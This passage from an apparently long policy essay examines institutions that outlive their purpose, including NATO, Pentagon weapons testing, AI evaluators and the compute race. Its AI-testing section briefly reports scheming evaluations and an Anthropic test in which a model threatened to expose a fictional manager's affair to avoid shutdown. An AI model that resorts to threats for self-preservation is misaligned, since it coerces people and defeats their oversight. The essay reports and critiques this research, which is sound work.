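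The test is crude. If the model predicts $10 billion of trade and the members trade $8 billion, Gray would call the organisation a zombie even if they had traded only $5 billion before joining. An organisation could also pass because its members would have traded heavily without it. Gray also counted some renamed organisations separately, including several successive versions of a Central Asian grouping that Lewis's rules might have treated as one survivor.

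A trade organisation classed as a zombie may have taken on work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, did little for trade but began sending peacekeepers to the region's wars in 1990. In *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), Gray later added inertia and change to the categories. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record.

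Many zombie organisations probably aren't self-sustaining in the full sense. Gray found that organisations did better when they could attract good staff and had the freedom to act. That explains why some stagnate, but not why governments keep them. Governments may remain members simply out of inertia, because membership is cheap and leaving is awkward.

### NATO after 1991

NATO is the best-known disputed case of an institution outliving its purpose. Its members signed a treaty in 1949 to defend one another, mainly out of fear of the Soviet Union, which broke up in December 1991. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz predicted in 1993 that NATO might survive the short term but would end within years. Instead it took on peacekeeping in the Balkans and admitted new members from eastern Europe.

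Robert McCalla (1996) thought theories based only on outside threats couldn't explain NATO's survival after the Cold War. NATO had a large staff with an interest in its survival, and governments found it easier to adapt an existing alliance than to build another. This is close to the third condition. Celeste Wallander (2000) put more weight on what NATO could do. Some of its assets were useful only against the Soviet Union, but its practices of joint planning, negotiation and sharing military information also helped its members trust one another. They still needed that trust after 1991, so on her account part of NATO's original purpose had never lapsed.

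The North Atlantic Treaty doesn't mention the Soviet Union, so even its stated purpose is open to argument. If the purpose was to contain the Soviet Union, it ended in 1991, but if it was to protect members from attack, it never ended, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it urgent again. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

Some critics, notably John Mearsheimer, blame NATO's expansion for provoking Russia. If they are right, NATO helped to create the threat that now justifies it, which would be an extreme case of self-reinforcement. Its defenders reply that eastern European countries wanted to join because they already feared Russia, and that Russia attacked a country outside the alliance. NATO's survival can't settle this dispute, but it does show the danger of closing an institution during a quiet period, since governments would have found it very hard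 to rebuild NATO in 2022.

### Changes of name and mission in AI testing

Most AI evaluation bodies date from 2023 or later, and the dangers they were set up to study still exist. These bodies haven't yet outlived their purpose, so any claim that they are self-sustaining is a forecast. Some have already changed their names or missions, which gives a little evidence about how they might behave if their purpose lapsed.

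The American institute has survived the kind of political change that Lewis found dangerous. The Biden administration set it up after an October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "Safety". It now concentrates on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. Hatheway notes that CAISI described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and that industry sources had told *The New York Times* it was "sidelined".

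Under Lewis's rules this probably wouldn't count as an ending, because the centre stayed inside NIST. It survived partly because its testers and its agreements with developers were useful to an administration with different priorities, much as Wallander argued about NATO's assets. But the new purpose includes much of the old one, and models that can help with hacking have become more dangerous since 2023.

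If the centre followed the pattern that Carpenter and Lewis found, its risk of closure would peak around the end of 2028, just before the next president takes office. Judging by Lewis's estimates, Representative Obernolte's plan to establish the centre in law might roughly halve that risk, but it would also make the centre harder to close if it stopped being useful. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from agencies of the last century, most of them larger than the centre.

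Britain's AI Security Institute, now on its fourth name, began in 2023 as a taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its public mission, but its budget has since grown. The institute may have adjusted its purpose to keep its funding, but the risks it kept also seemed the most urgent, and it continued to study whether people could lose control of AI.

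METR says it historically measured what AI agents could do on a computer. It now also studies whether they might take actions that nobody intended, and whether people could detect and contain those actions. Unlike the March of Dimes, which moved on to other causes after polio receded, METR widened its work because the danger had come closer. Earlier versions of its website listed finding new cybersecurity flaws among the things AI would probably be able to do one day, and METR removed the item because AI can now do it.

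METR's stated mission is to publish evidence about advanced AI "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Unlike eradicating polio, this mission can never be completed, because the world could always make another mistake. The broad mission lets METR respond to new dangers, but donors can't use it to decide when to stop paying.

Evaluators could also keep the field going by producing alarming results. In July 2025, researchers at Britain's institute found that many tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In a well-known Anthropic test, a model threatened to reveal a fictional manager's affair to avoid being shut down, but Anthropic's researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options. They defended this as a way to find out what a model might do under pressure.

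In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, said that people in AI safety often talk about using frightening demonstrations to persuade policymakers and so get more funding. Mayne thought the tactic valid but wanted it kept separate from scientific measurement. If alarming results bring in money that pays for more alarming results, the field could keep growing even if the danger did not. The criticism of scheming research is evidence against this, because it came from an institute that depends on public concern about AI. Its researchers did call for more rigorous work on scheming, which would also need funding, but that is the right recommendation if the danger is real.

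### Old tests and old thresholds

Tests can also outlive their usefulness. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 short programming problems. OpenAI's model at the time solved about 29% of them on the first attempt. By October 2024, Anthropic was reporting almost 94% for one of its models. A test is "saturated" when the best models all score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them. Companies kept reporting HumanEval scores after it was saturated, partly because other companies did.

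For a test of dangerous abilities, saturation is more serious. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that every dangerous model passes the test. While only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

Once 95% of harmless models pass too, the same result raises the probability that a model is dangerous only to 21%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the test. Anthropic had this problem with its quick tests of biological knowledge. A saturated test can still help with small models, since one that fails is probably safe, but for the most capable models it can become the sort of ritual Power described.

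A law that named a particular test would make this worse. The EU's code of practice instead asks developers for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, according to Transformer, which should push them to replace old tests. How well this works depends on the quality of the science behind the evaluations. Mayne was also working on a review of 445 AI evaluations, which found that papers often failed to define what they were measuring and claimed more than their evidence supported.

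Compute thresholds have aged in a similar way. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order is no longer in force, but California's 2025 law uses the same number. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²⁴ today, which is below even the EU's threshold. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by giving it more compute when it answers.

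This isn't enough to make the thresholds self-sustaining. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defended them as a first filter, because developers can estimate training compute before building a model, and regulators can then look more closely at models above the threshold. The most capable models are still above it. Legislators have also provided for revision. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the European Commission can change its threshold or add individual models that fall below it. The thresholds would start to look self-sustaining if reviewers repeatedly found that they missed dangerous models, but lawmakers kept them because companies had built compliance systems around them.

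### If loss of control were solved

If researchers showed that people could reliably keep control of any AI system, however capable, few of the main testing bodies would have an obvious reason to close.

| Body | Work that would remain | Who could close it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Measuring abilities and other risks | Its board, or its donors by leaving |
| Apollo Research | Little of its best-known work, on deception | Its directors |
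| SecureBio | Nearly all of it | Its board |
| The American centre | Nearly all of it, since it focuses on misuse | The commerce secretary or Congress |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Most of its work on weapons, hacking and crime | Ministers |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the rest of the AI Act | The Commission, though ending its legal duties would take a new law |

Most of these bodies would have good reason to stay open, because they also study dangers that would still exist. METR and Apollo would be better tests of whether an institution closes once its purpose is gone. METR describes its work as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, so it would have lost its central question. It would still have skilled staff, donors and relationships with every major developer, just as the March of Dimes still had its chapters in 1955.

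Someone would first have to decide that the problem was solved. Evaluators understand the evidence best, but some would lose their jobs if they decided it was. Developers would save money and trouble, so they would have the opposite bias. Polio was easier to judge because doctors could count the cases, as they did in the Salk vaccine's field trial, which involved 1.8 million schoolchildren. A method that controlled this year's AI models might fail on next year's, so someone would have to keep checking, though perhaps a much smaller organisation could do it.

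### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause closes an institution on a set date unless legislators renew it. In principle, this means inertia ends the institution rather than preserving it. The evidence on whether such clauses work is mixed.

Eleven of the 63 New Deal bodies had a sunset clause. These lasted 21.6 years on average, against 29.8 years for the others, but Boin and colleagues found no significant effect after allowing for other differences between the bodies. With only 11 cases, their estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a cut of about 30% in the yearly risk of closure or a quadrupling. Lewis found a much clearer effect for agencies designed to be temporary, whose yearly risk of ending was about 3.7 times that of other agencies.

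Many of Lewis's temporary agencies had a specific job to finish. The Resolution Trust Corporation, for example, sold off the assets of failed savings banks. Finishing the job may have done more to close these agencies than a set end date did. The eight New Deal bodies that provided emergency relief lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the other New Deal bodies. Boin and colleagues think the relief bodies closed because poverty and unemployment had eased, and that sunset clauses had little effect.

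They also suggest that a sunset clause can protect an institution. Opponents may not bother to attack a body they expect to disappear, while its staff have a strong reason to prove themselves indispensable before the deadline. Legislators creating the body may even add the clause mainly to win over critics.

Some governments have made sunset reviews routine. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and most other American states soon followed, although several later repealed or suspended theirs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants a federal commission to review whether agencies and programmes are needed. Such a commission would have to avoid becoming another of Power's rituals, in which agencies prepare thick files every ten years and legislators renew the agencies without reading much of the material.

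An end date alone would be risky for an AI evaluator, since the danger might be at its worst when that date arrived. Its founders could instead write down what result would make its work unnecessary and name someone outside the organisation to judge when it had been achieved. The World Health Organization did something like this with smallpox. An international commission examined the evidence that the disease was gone and certified its eradication in December 1979, and the programme wound down.

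## How defence programmes keep themselves going

Defence programmes rarely reach an obvious end. The smallpox programme could close because a commission certified that the disease was gone, but nobody can certify that a country is safe from attack. It is also hard to tell whether a factory is still making a weapon because of a foreign threat or because people depend on the work.

### Contractors, departments and committees

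President Dwight Eisenhower gave the best-known warning about this in January 1961, three days before leaving office. According to the National Archives transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, he said the United States used to have no arms industry in peacetime but now had a vast and permanent one. He asked the government to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex".

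In the same passage, Eisenhower said that the country recognised the "imperative need" for this industry. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Ike Really Said* argues that people who use his phrase as an insult have misread him. His warning also covered "unsought" influence. Such influence wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires deliberate action by the industry, but it could still keep a programme going after its purpose had lapsed.

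In *The Iron Triangle* (1981), Gordon Adams studied eight large contractors and described how such influence might work. The company wants contracts, the Defense Department wants weapons, and members of the congressional committees want jobs in their districts. Each can give another what it needs, and all three share information and staff that outsiders lack. The triangle explains who will defend a programme but not whether Congress will cancel it, because cancelled programmes usually have the same three defenders.

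In the early 1970s, the political scientist James Kurth noticed that when a large aerospace production line was finishing one contract, the government tended to give it another for a similar product. He called this the follow-on imperative. Lockheed's Georgia plant built the C-141 transport aircraft and then the C-5. A government-owned plant in Fort Worth, Texas, has built the B-58 bomber and the F-111, F-16 and F-35 fighters in turn. An idle line loses its skilled workers, so officials who expect to need it later have a reason to keep it busy, and local politicians want to keep the jobs.

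A run of contracts doesn't prove that the government was trying to keep a factory open, because a company that has just built one missile may also be the best one to build the next. The F-111 is better evidence. In 1962, military evaluators preferred Boeing's design, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara chose General Dynamics, whose B-58 line in Fort Worth was just finishing. McNamara's stated reason was that the Air Force and Navy versions of the General Dynamics aircraft would share more parts than Boeing's.

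Contractors can also spread their suppliers across many electoral districts. In 2009, Lockheed Martin's supporters said that the F-22 fighter sustained 95,000 jobs in 44 states. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wanted to end production anyway, President Obama threatened a veto, and the Senate voted 58 to 40 to stop at 187 aircraft. James Lindsay (1990) found that legislators' general political views predicted their votes on nuclear weapons programmes much better than local economic benefits did. Spreading the work probably helps most when few legislators feel strongly about the weapon itself.

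### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, wrote down a simple model of arms races that helps to separate outside threats from domestic pressure. If x is one country's level of arms and y is its rival's, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The left-hand side is how fast the country is arming. Here k is how strongly the country reacts to its rival, a is how strongly the cost of arms holds it back, and g is a constant pressure to arm. Richardson thought of g mainly as grievances against the other country, but it can also represent standing domestic pressure, such as that from Adams's triangle.

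Suppose that k = 0.3, a = 0.5 and g = 10 for both countries. Each settles at 50, where the pressures cancel out:

0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 0

If the rival disappears, y becomes zero and the country disarms, but only to a level of 20, where 0.5x = 10. The level falls gradually, to about 31 after two years and 22 or 23 after five. An observer in the second year could easily mistake this slow adjustment for a programme that will never shrink.

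If the rival stays and the country removes only its own domestic pressure, its arms fall from 50 to 18.75, a drop of more than 31. So the original 50 can't be split into 20 from domestic pressure and 30 from the threat, because each country's domestic pressure also makes the other more afraid. If both countries removed their domestic pressure, both would eventually disarm completely. If k were larger than a, neither country's arms would settle at any level while the domestic pressure lasted.

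### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. In 1958, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop forecast 2,000 by 1963, compared with 130 for America. By early 1960 the agencies had lowered their estimate, but they still expected about 140 to 200 by mid-1961.

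These figures were based largely on what Soviet factories could build. American U-2 spy planes had found no large deployment, but they had photographed only part of the country, and the flights over it ended when the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960.

Several people and organisations stood to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force, which tended to give the highest estimates, wanted more missiles and bombers. Convair built the Atlas missile, and one of its vice-presidents, Thomas Lanphier, told Senator Stuart Symington that the official figures were too low. Symington, a former Air Force secretary, wanted to be president. John F. Kennedy, who beat him to the Democratic nomination in 1960, campaigned on the missile gap. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained by exaggerating his country's strength, and boasted that its factories were turning out missiles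 like sausages. The Americans were not necessarily lying, since they had little evidence and the danger was plausible.

Better evidence came from Corona, a secret satellite that dropped its film back to Earth. It returned its first pictures in August 1960. By September 1961, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States already had several dozen intercontinental missiles and about 80 shorter-range ones on submarines, so the gap was in America's favour.

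American missile programmes kept growing even after McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The administration sped up the Minuteman missile and the Polaris submarine the following month, and by 1967 the country had 1,000 Minutemen, 54 Titan IIs and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball concluded that these numbers depended more on bargaining with the Air Force and Congress than on military analysis.

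The missile programme still wasn't fully self-sustaining. It had a real purpose in deterring a Soviet attack, and the new missiles were better protected against surprise attack than the Atlas. McNamara refused Air Force requests for many more Minutemen and stopped the B-70 bomber at two prototypes. The false forecast had helped to start a rapid build-up, but by the time it was proved wrong, the build-up had other reasons behind it and many supporters.

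Richardson's equation suggests how a mistake like this can partly come true. Suppose one country is at 50 but its rival believes it is at 100. The rival arms until it reaches

(0.3 × 100 + 10) ÷ 0.5 = 80

The first country sees the 80 and raises its own arms from 50 to 68. By about 1970, the Soviet Union did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States, partly because of this kind of reaction and partly because of its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

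### Tanks the Army didn't ask for

Domestic pressure is clearest when Congress buys a weapon that the service using it doesn't want. In 2011 the Army planned to stop upgrading Abrams tanks for several years at the government-owned plant in Lima, Ohio, run by General Dynamics. It had enough modern tanks and hoped to save as much as $3 billion before a new version was ready in 2017. Congress instead added nearly half a billion dollars over two years to keep the work going. General Ray Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, said the Army would have spent the money differently.

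Ohio's legislators argued that if the plant closed, it would lose its welders and its more than 500 suppliers might go out of business, which would make reopening slow and expensive. They were openly using Kurth's follow-on imperative as a reason to keep the plant running. Their argument looks stronger in hindsight, because Poland ordered 250 new Abrams tanks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States had a working plant to supply them. Congress may have been protecting the country's ability to build tanks as well as jobs, but it overruled the Army, which was best placed to judge whether that ability was worth the price.

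### Why Congress created an independent tester

Until 1983, the people who tested American weapons mostly worked for the services that wanted to buy them. That June, Frank Conahan of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the results to a Senate committee. Conahan (1983), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, gave these examples:

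- The Navy's testers recommended against approving the F/A-18 aircraft for attack missions, partly because its range was too short. The Navy recommended full production anyway.
- The Air Force approved new electronics for the B-52 bomber in July 1979 and began testing them under realistic conditions in June 1980.
- The Army's testers found several weaknesses in the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The summary that Congress received left them out.

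At the same hearing, Senator William Roth said that contractors and officials whose reputations were at stake wanted to start production as fast as possible. Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) quotes him as saying that haste had benefits if someone independent checked the weapon.

Congress created that check, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), later in 1983, despite what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* calls vehement objections from Pentagon leaders and the defence industry. The services still run most tests, but the director approves their plans and, before full production, tells Congress and the defence secretary whether the tests were adequate and the weapon works. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the director can communicate directly with the secretary without anyone's approval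 and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. A president who removes a director must tell Congress why.

GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined 13 weapons and found that the Pentagon's operational testing office had made testing more realistic and thorough. For example, the office insisted that soldiers carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a faulty part, which the Army redesigned. The armed services often complained that extra tests wasted time and money. The office can't stop a weapon from going into production, so, like METR, it has influence mainly because other people read its reports.

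### The Bradley tests

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle, which carries infantry into battle, shows why the details of a test matter. In the mid-1980s, the Army fired anti-tank weapons at it to see how well the crew would survive. A different Pentagon office monitored these "live-fire" tests; DOT&E took over that work about a decade later.

According to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986), the first round of tests didn't give a realistic picture. The Army had set conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable, and its report left out expected casualties. The official monitoring the tests found that the Army had avoided destroying the vehicle by aiming away from critical areas, even though ammunition stored inside was a major danger to the crew.

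That official was James Burton, an Air Force colonel. In *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), Burton wrote that the Army had filled fuel tanks with water, which doesn't burn. By his account, the Air Force ordered him to Alaska during the dispute and withdrew the order after members of Congress objected. It later ordered another transfer, and he retired.

There was also a genuine technical disagreement. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) separates the chance that an enemy destroys a vehicle into three parts, and gives this example:

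0.4 (engages it) × 0.7 (hits it) × 0.5 (destroys it) = 14%

Live-fire tests measure only how well a vehicle withstands being hit, so a vehicle that is hard to hit could do badly in the test and still be reasonably safe in battle. Some experts preferred computer models, which could cover many more situations than a few expensive shots. GAO found that the models poorly represented how crews were hurt, and that tests on fully loaded vehicles had already produced surprises.

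The Army suspended a second round of tests in 1986 because of a disagreement with the Defense Department, but production continued. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that the Army would have bought 5,000 of its planned 6,882 Bradleys by the time the tests finished in 1988.

Congress responded with a law requiring live-fire tests before a new weapon goes beyond limited early production, unless the defense secretary grants a waiver. According to the text reproduced by the National Academies, the weapon's own budget pays for the tests. This resembles the client-pays model, but the programme can't shop around for a lenient tester, which is the most dangerous part of that model. The dispute did improve the Bradley. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) records that the Army's changes by then included more armour, liners to protect the crew from flying debris and different storage for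 fuel and ammunition.

### The cuts of 2025

DOT&E has survived several attempts to weaken or close it. In 1995 a House committee recommended repealing the law that established it. The Senate responded that August with a unanimous resolution supporting the office, but negotiators from the two chambers were still considering repeal in December. Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, warned the Senate that repeal would mean "students grading their own exams", and the law stayed in place.

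In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, without repealing any law. He expected this to save $300 million a year. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

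Sources differ on how many civilian posts there were before the number fell to 30. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89, while a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) gives 126, citing GAO's slides. By January 2026 the number had recovered to 45.

The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancelled programmes. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route. Staff worried that the services could use that route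 to avoid tests.

GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that safety might not suffer. The testing office has also continued to criticise weapons. In its report on 2025, it judged a new radar jammer unsuitable for operations and recorded one success in three tests of a Navy missile, according to FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports*.

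*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. If so, officials were protecting a programme from the office that would oversee its testing. That still wouldn't prove regulatory capture, because nobody has shown that contractors asked for the cuts. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth whether industry had helped decide which programmes to drop from the list.

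By then the office had also become less visible. On 30 July 2026, it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026). That danger is plausible, but the law requires an unclassified version of each report. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the website in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses, and republished them.

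### Why the tester is easier to cut

Hegseth expected to save $300 million, which the Pentagon would spend in about two and a half hours under the $1.07 trillion that a Senate committee recommended for defence in fiscal 2027. A weapons programme gives contracts to hundreds of suppliers. The test office causes delays and reports problems, and most of the soldiers and taxpayers it protects have never heard of it. A defense secretary could remove most of its staff with a memo, but the Army couldn't pause one tank plant for a few years.

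The office's legal status protected it from closure, as Lewis's findings about agencies created by Congress would suggest, but didn't protect its capacity. Congress has since required the defense secretary to request enough money for the director's legal duties, but Warren and Norcross say the department isn't complying. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* points out that Congress can't directly enforce such a requirement and has to use investigations, impeachment or its control of spending.

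Congress may soon try. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Reed called the 2025 cuts "reckless and damaging".

### Programmes and subsidies that ended

Defence spending can fall a long way when a threat recedes. After allowing for inflation, American defence spending fell by about a third between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, and spending on new equipment fell by roughly two-thirds. The Air Force had planned to buy 132 B-2 bombers and got 21. The overall fall was smaller than the 60% in Richardson's example, but the numbers in that example are invented, and Russia kept its nuclear weapons, so part of the threat remained.

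Congress also found a way to close military bases, which legislators usually fight to keep open. After a 1977 law made closures harder, the Pentagon closed almost no major bases for a decade. A new procedure, first used in 1988 and revised in 1990, had an independent commission choose which bases to close. Under the 1990 version, the Pentagon proposed a list, the commission revised it, and the president accepted or rejected it as a whole. If the president accepted the list, it took effect unless Congress voted down all of it.

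Suppose a list of bases to close has 20 bases in 20 districts. If Congress voted on each base separately, the 20 representatives could promise to protect one another's bases and recruit colleagues who feared being next. When the House votes on the whole list, 415 of its 435 members have no base on it and can support the savings. Congress never rejected a list, and the first four rounds closed 97 major bases. But the fifth round, in 2005, cost about $35 billion to carry out instead of the expected $21 billion, and Congress has refused later requests for another round.

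Sematech is a rarer case, because the recipients gave up the money. Fourteen American chip companies formed this research consortium in 1987, when they were losing the market to Japan, and the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year. By 1994 American companies had regained much of their market position, and Sematech's board decided to stop taking federal money after fiscal 1996.

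Sematech's members had other customers and already paid half the cost, so losing the subsidy didn't threaten their survival. Independence also made it easier to work with foreign companies. The consortium continued after the subsidy ended and later admitted foreign members. Economists still disagree about how much Sematech contributed to the industry's recovery.

### The realist reply

Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the balance of power between states, think these domestic explanations miss the main cause. American defence spending more than tripled after North Korea invaded the South in 1950, fell after the Korean and Vietnam wars, and rose again after the attacks of September 2001. The iron triangle existed throughout the later Cold War, so it can't easily explain why spending fell as well as rose. Between 2021 and 2024, Poland nearly doubled the share of its economy that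 it spends on defence, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains this much better than Polish contractors do.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes a similar case. It cites threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and puts the proposed budget at only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average. The comparison shows that the country can afford the spending, but not that it needs it, because threats don't necessarily grow with the American economy. The committee, whose members are one corner of Adams's triangle, also acknowledges that the budget would be the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history, even after adjusting for inflation.

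The realists seem right about the large movements in total spending. Domestic pressure better explains which weapons the money buys, where companies build them and how slowly production stops. But the two explanations overlap, because governments respond to the threat they believe exists, and the services that want the weapons help to estimate that threat. In 1961 satellite images could correct the Air Force's estimate of Soviet missiles because missile launchers are large and stay in one place. An estimate of what China intends to do in ten years is much harder to check.

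## The race for computing power as a self-sustaining arrangement

By the end of October 2026, five American companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, most of it on data centres for AI. That is nearly three times the defence budget that the Senate committee recommended for fiscal 2027, though the companies will spread it over many years. These commitments are the largest part of the compute race, the competition among companies and states to have the most computing power for AI. As with spending on weapons, it is hard to tell how much of this spending responds to a rival and how much would continue without one.

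### What the companies have signed

The five companies are Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts future leases, some lasting 30 years, at about $1.3 trillion of the total and other orders at $1.9 trillion. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is only a rough guide, because each company reports its figures differently and some of the money is unrelated to data centres.

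Accounting rules generally don't treat a lease as a liability until the building is ready to use, so most of these leases don't yet appear on the companies' balance sheets. Reuters earlier counted $1.09 trillion in leases that had not begun (*AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, The Spokesman-Review). Microsoft had the most, at $329 billion. Oracle's $260 billion was nearly seven times the lease liabilities already on its books. Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and it has warned investors that its customers' contracts may not match them.

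A chip maker may also invest in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chip maker's products. According to Horowitz in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, the International Monetary Fund counted 14 such deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt. The deals were linked to $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If one large customer stopped buying, its suppliers would lose both sales and the value of their investment.

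### What the government has added

President Trump announced Stargate, a data centre project led by OpenAI and its partners, at the White House in January 2025. That August the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, and Horowitz reports that Trump has since floated a stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips.

Military work has grown too. OpenAI changed its rules in January 2024 to allow military uses, and Google dropped its ban on weapons work a year later. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But these sums are small compared with the cost of the data centres. The department's AI budget request for 2024 was only $1.8 billion, even after more than doubling in three years, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Private customers, lenders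 and shareholders pay for most of the compute race, so it depends less on the Pentagon than Lockheed's fighter factories do.

The government also limits who can buy the chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer traces the policy partly to a commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and partly to officials from a think tank funded by the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. (The same foundation is Transformer's main funder.)

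These controls conflict with Nvidia's interests. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the race as a "double-edged sword" for companies such as Nvidia and Oracle, which lose foreign customers because of it. Nvidia has responded by encouraging other governments to build their own AI data centres, which would need its chips.

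The controls have not tightened steadily. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. That would have given the Treasury a financial interest in sales that the controls were meant to prevent. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 tightens the controls again. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

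| Part of the race | Who gains | Who would lose if it stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centre spending | Chip makers, builders, power companies and landlords | The same companies, their lenders, and anyone left paying for unused space |
| Government stakes and partnerships | Companies that get money, land or faster permits | Those companies, and politicians who promised growth |
| Military contracts | Contractors, and armed forces that find the tools useful | The same contractors and forces |
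| Chip export controls | American AI developers, and Chinese chip makers such as Huawei that face less competition | The same developers and chip makers, while Nvidia would gain |

### Why the spending might continue anyway

Suppose a company plans a $10 billion data centre and has already spent $7 billion when demand weakens, and it now expects the building to earn only $5 billion. It would not have started the project on those terms, but it still finishes the building because the remaining work costs $3 billion, less than the $5 billion it expects to earn. A signed lease has a similar effect, since the company owes the rent whether or not it uses the building. Spending could therefore continue for several years after the original reason for it has gone, even if every company acts sensibly and none of them lobbies.

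Companies that borrow to build data centres also need growth to repay their debt. Horowitz cites an estimate by the research company Gartner that owners of AI data centres would have to generate $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. A company that has borrowed in expectation of such growth can't easily slow down, even if its managers would prefer to.

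The wider economy also depends on the spending. *It's Already Happening*, a personal newsletter by Waters that cites government figures, reports that AI-related investment added 1.52 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew by 2%. This overstates the effect, because many of the chips and servers are imports, which don't count towards GDP. Waters also quotes David Sacks arguing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the US economy". Anyone who believes that has a reason to protect the spending whether or not it produces useful AI.

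Horowitz, a conservative columnist, fears that the government will eventually use competition with China to justify a bailout. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop loans for chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI, though that is an easy promise to make when share prices are rising.

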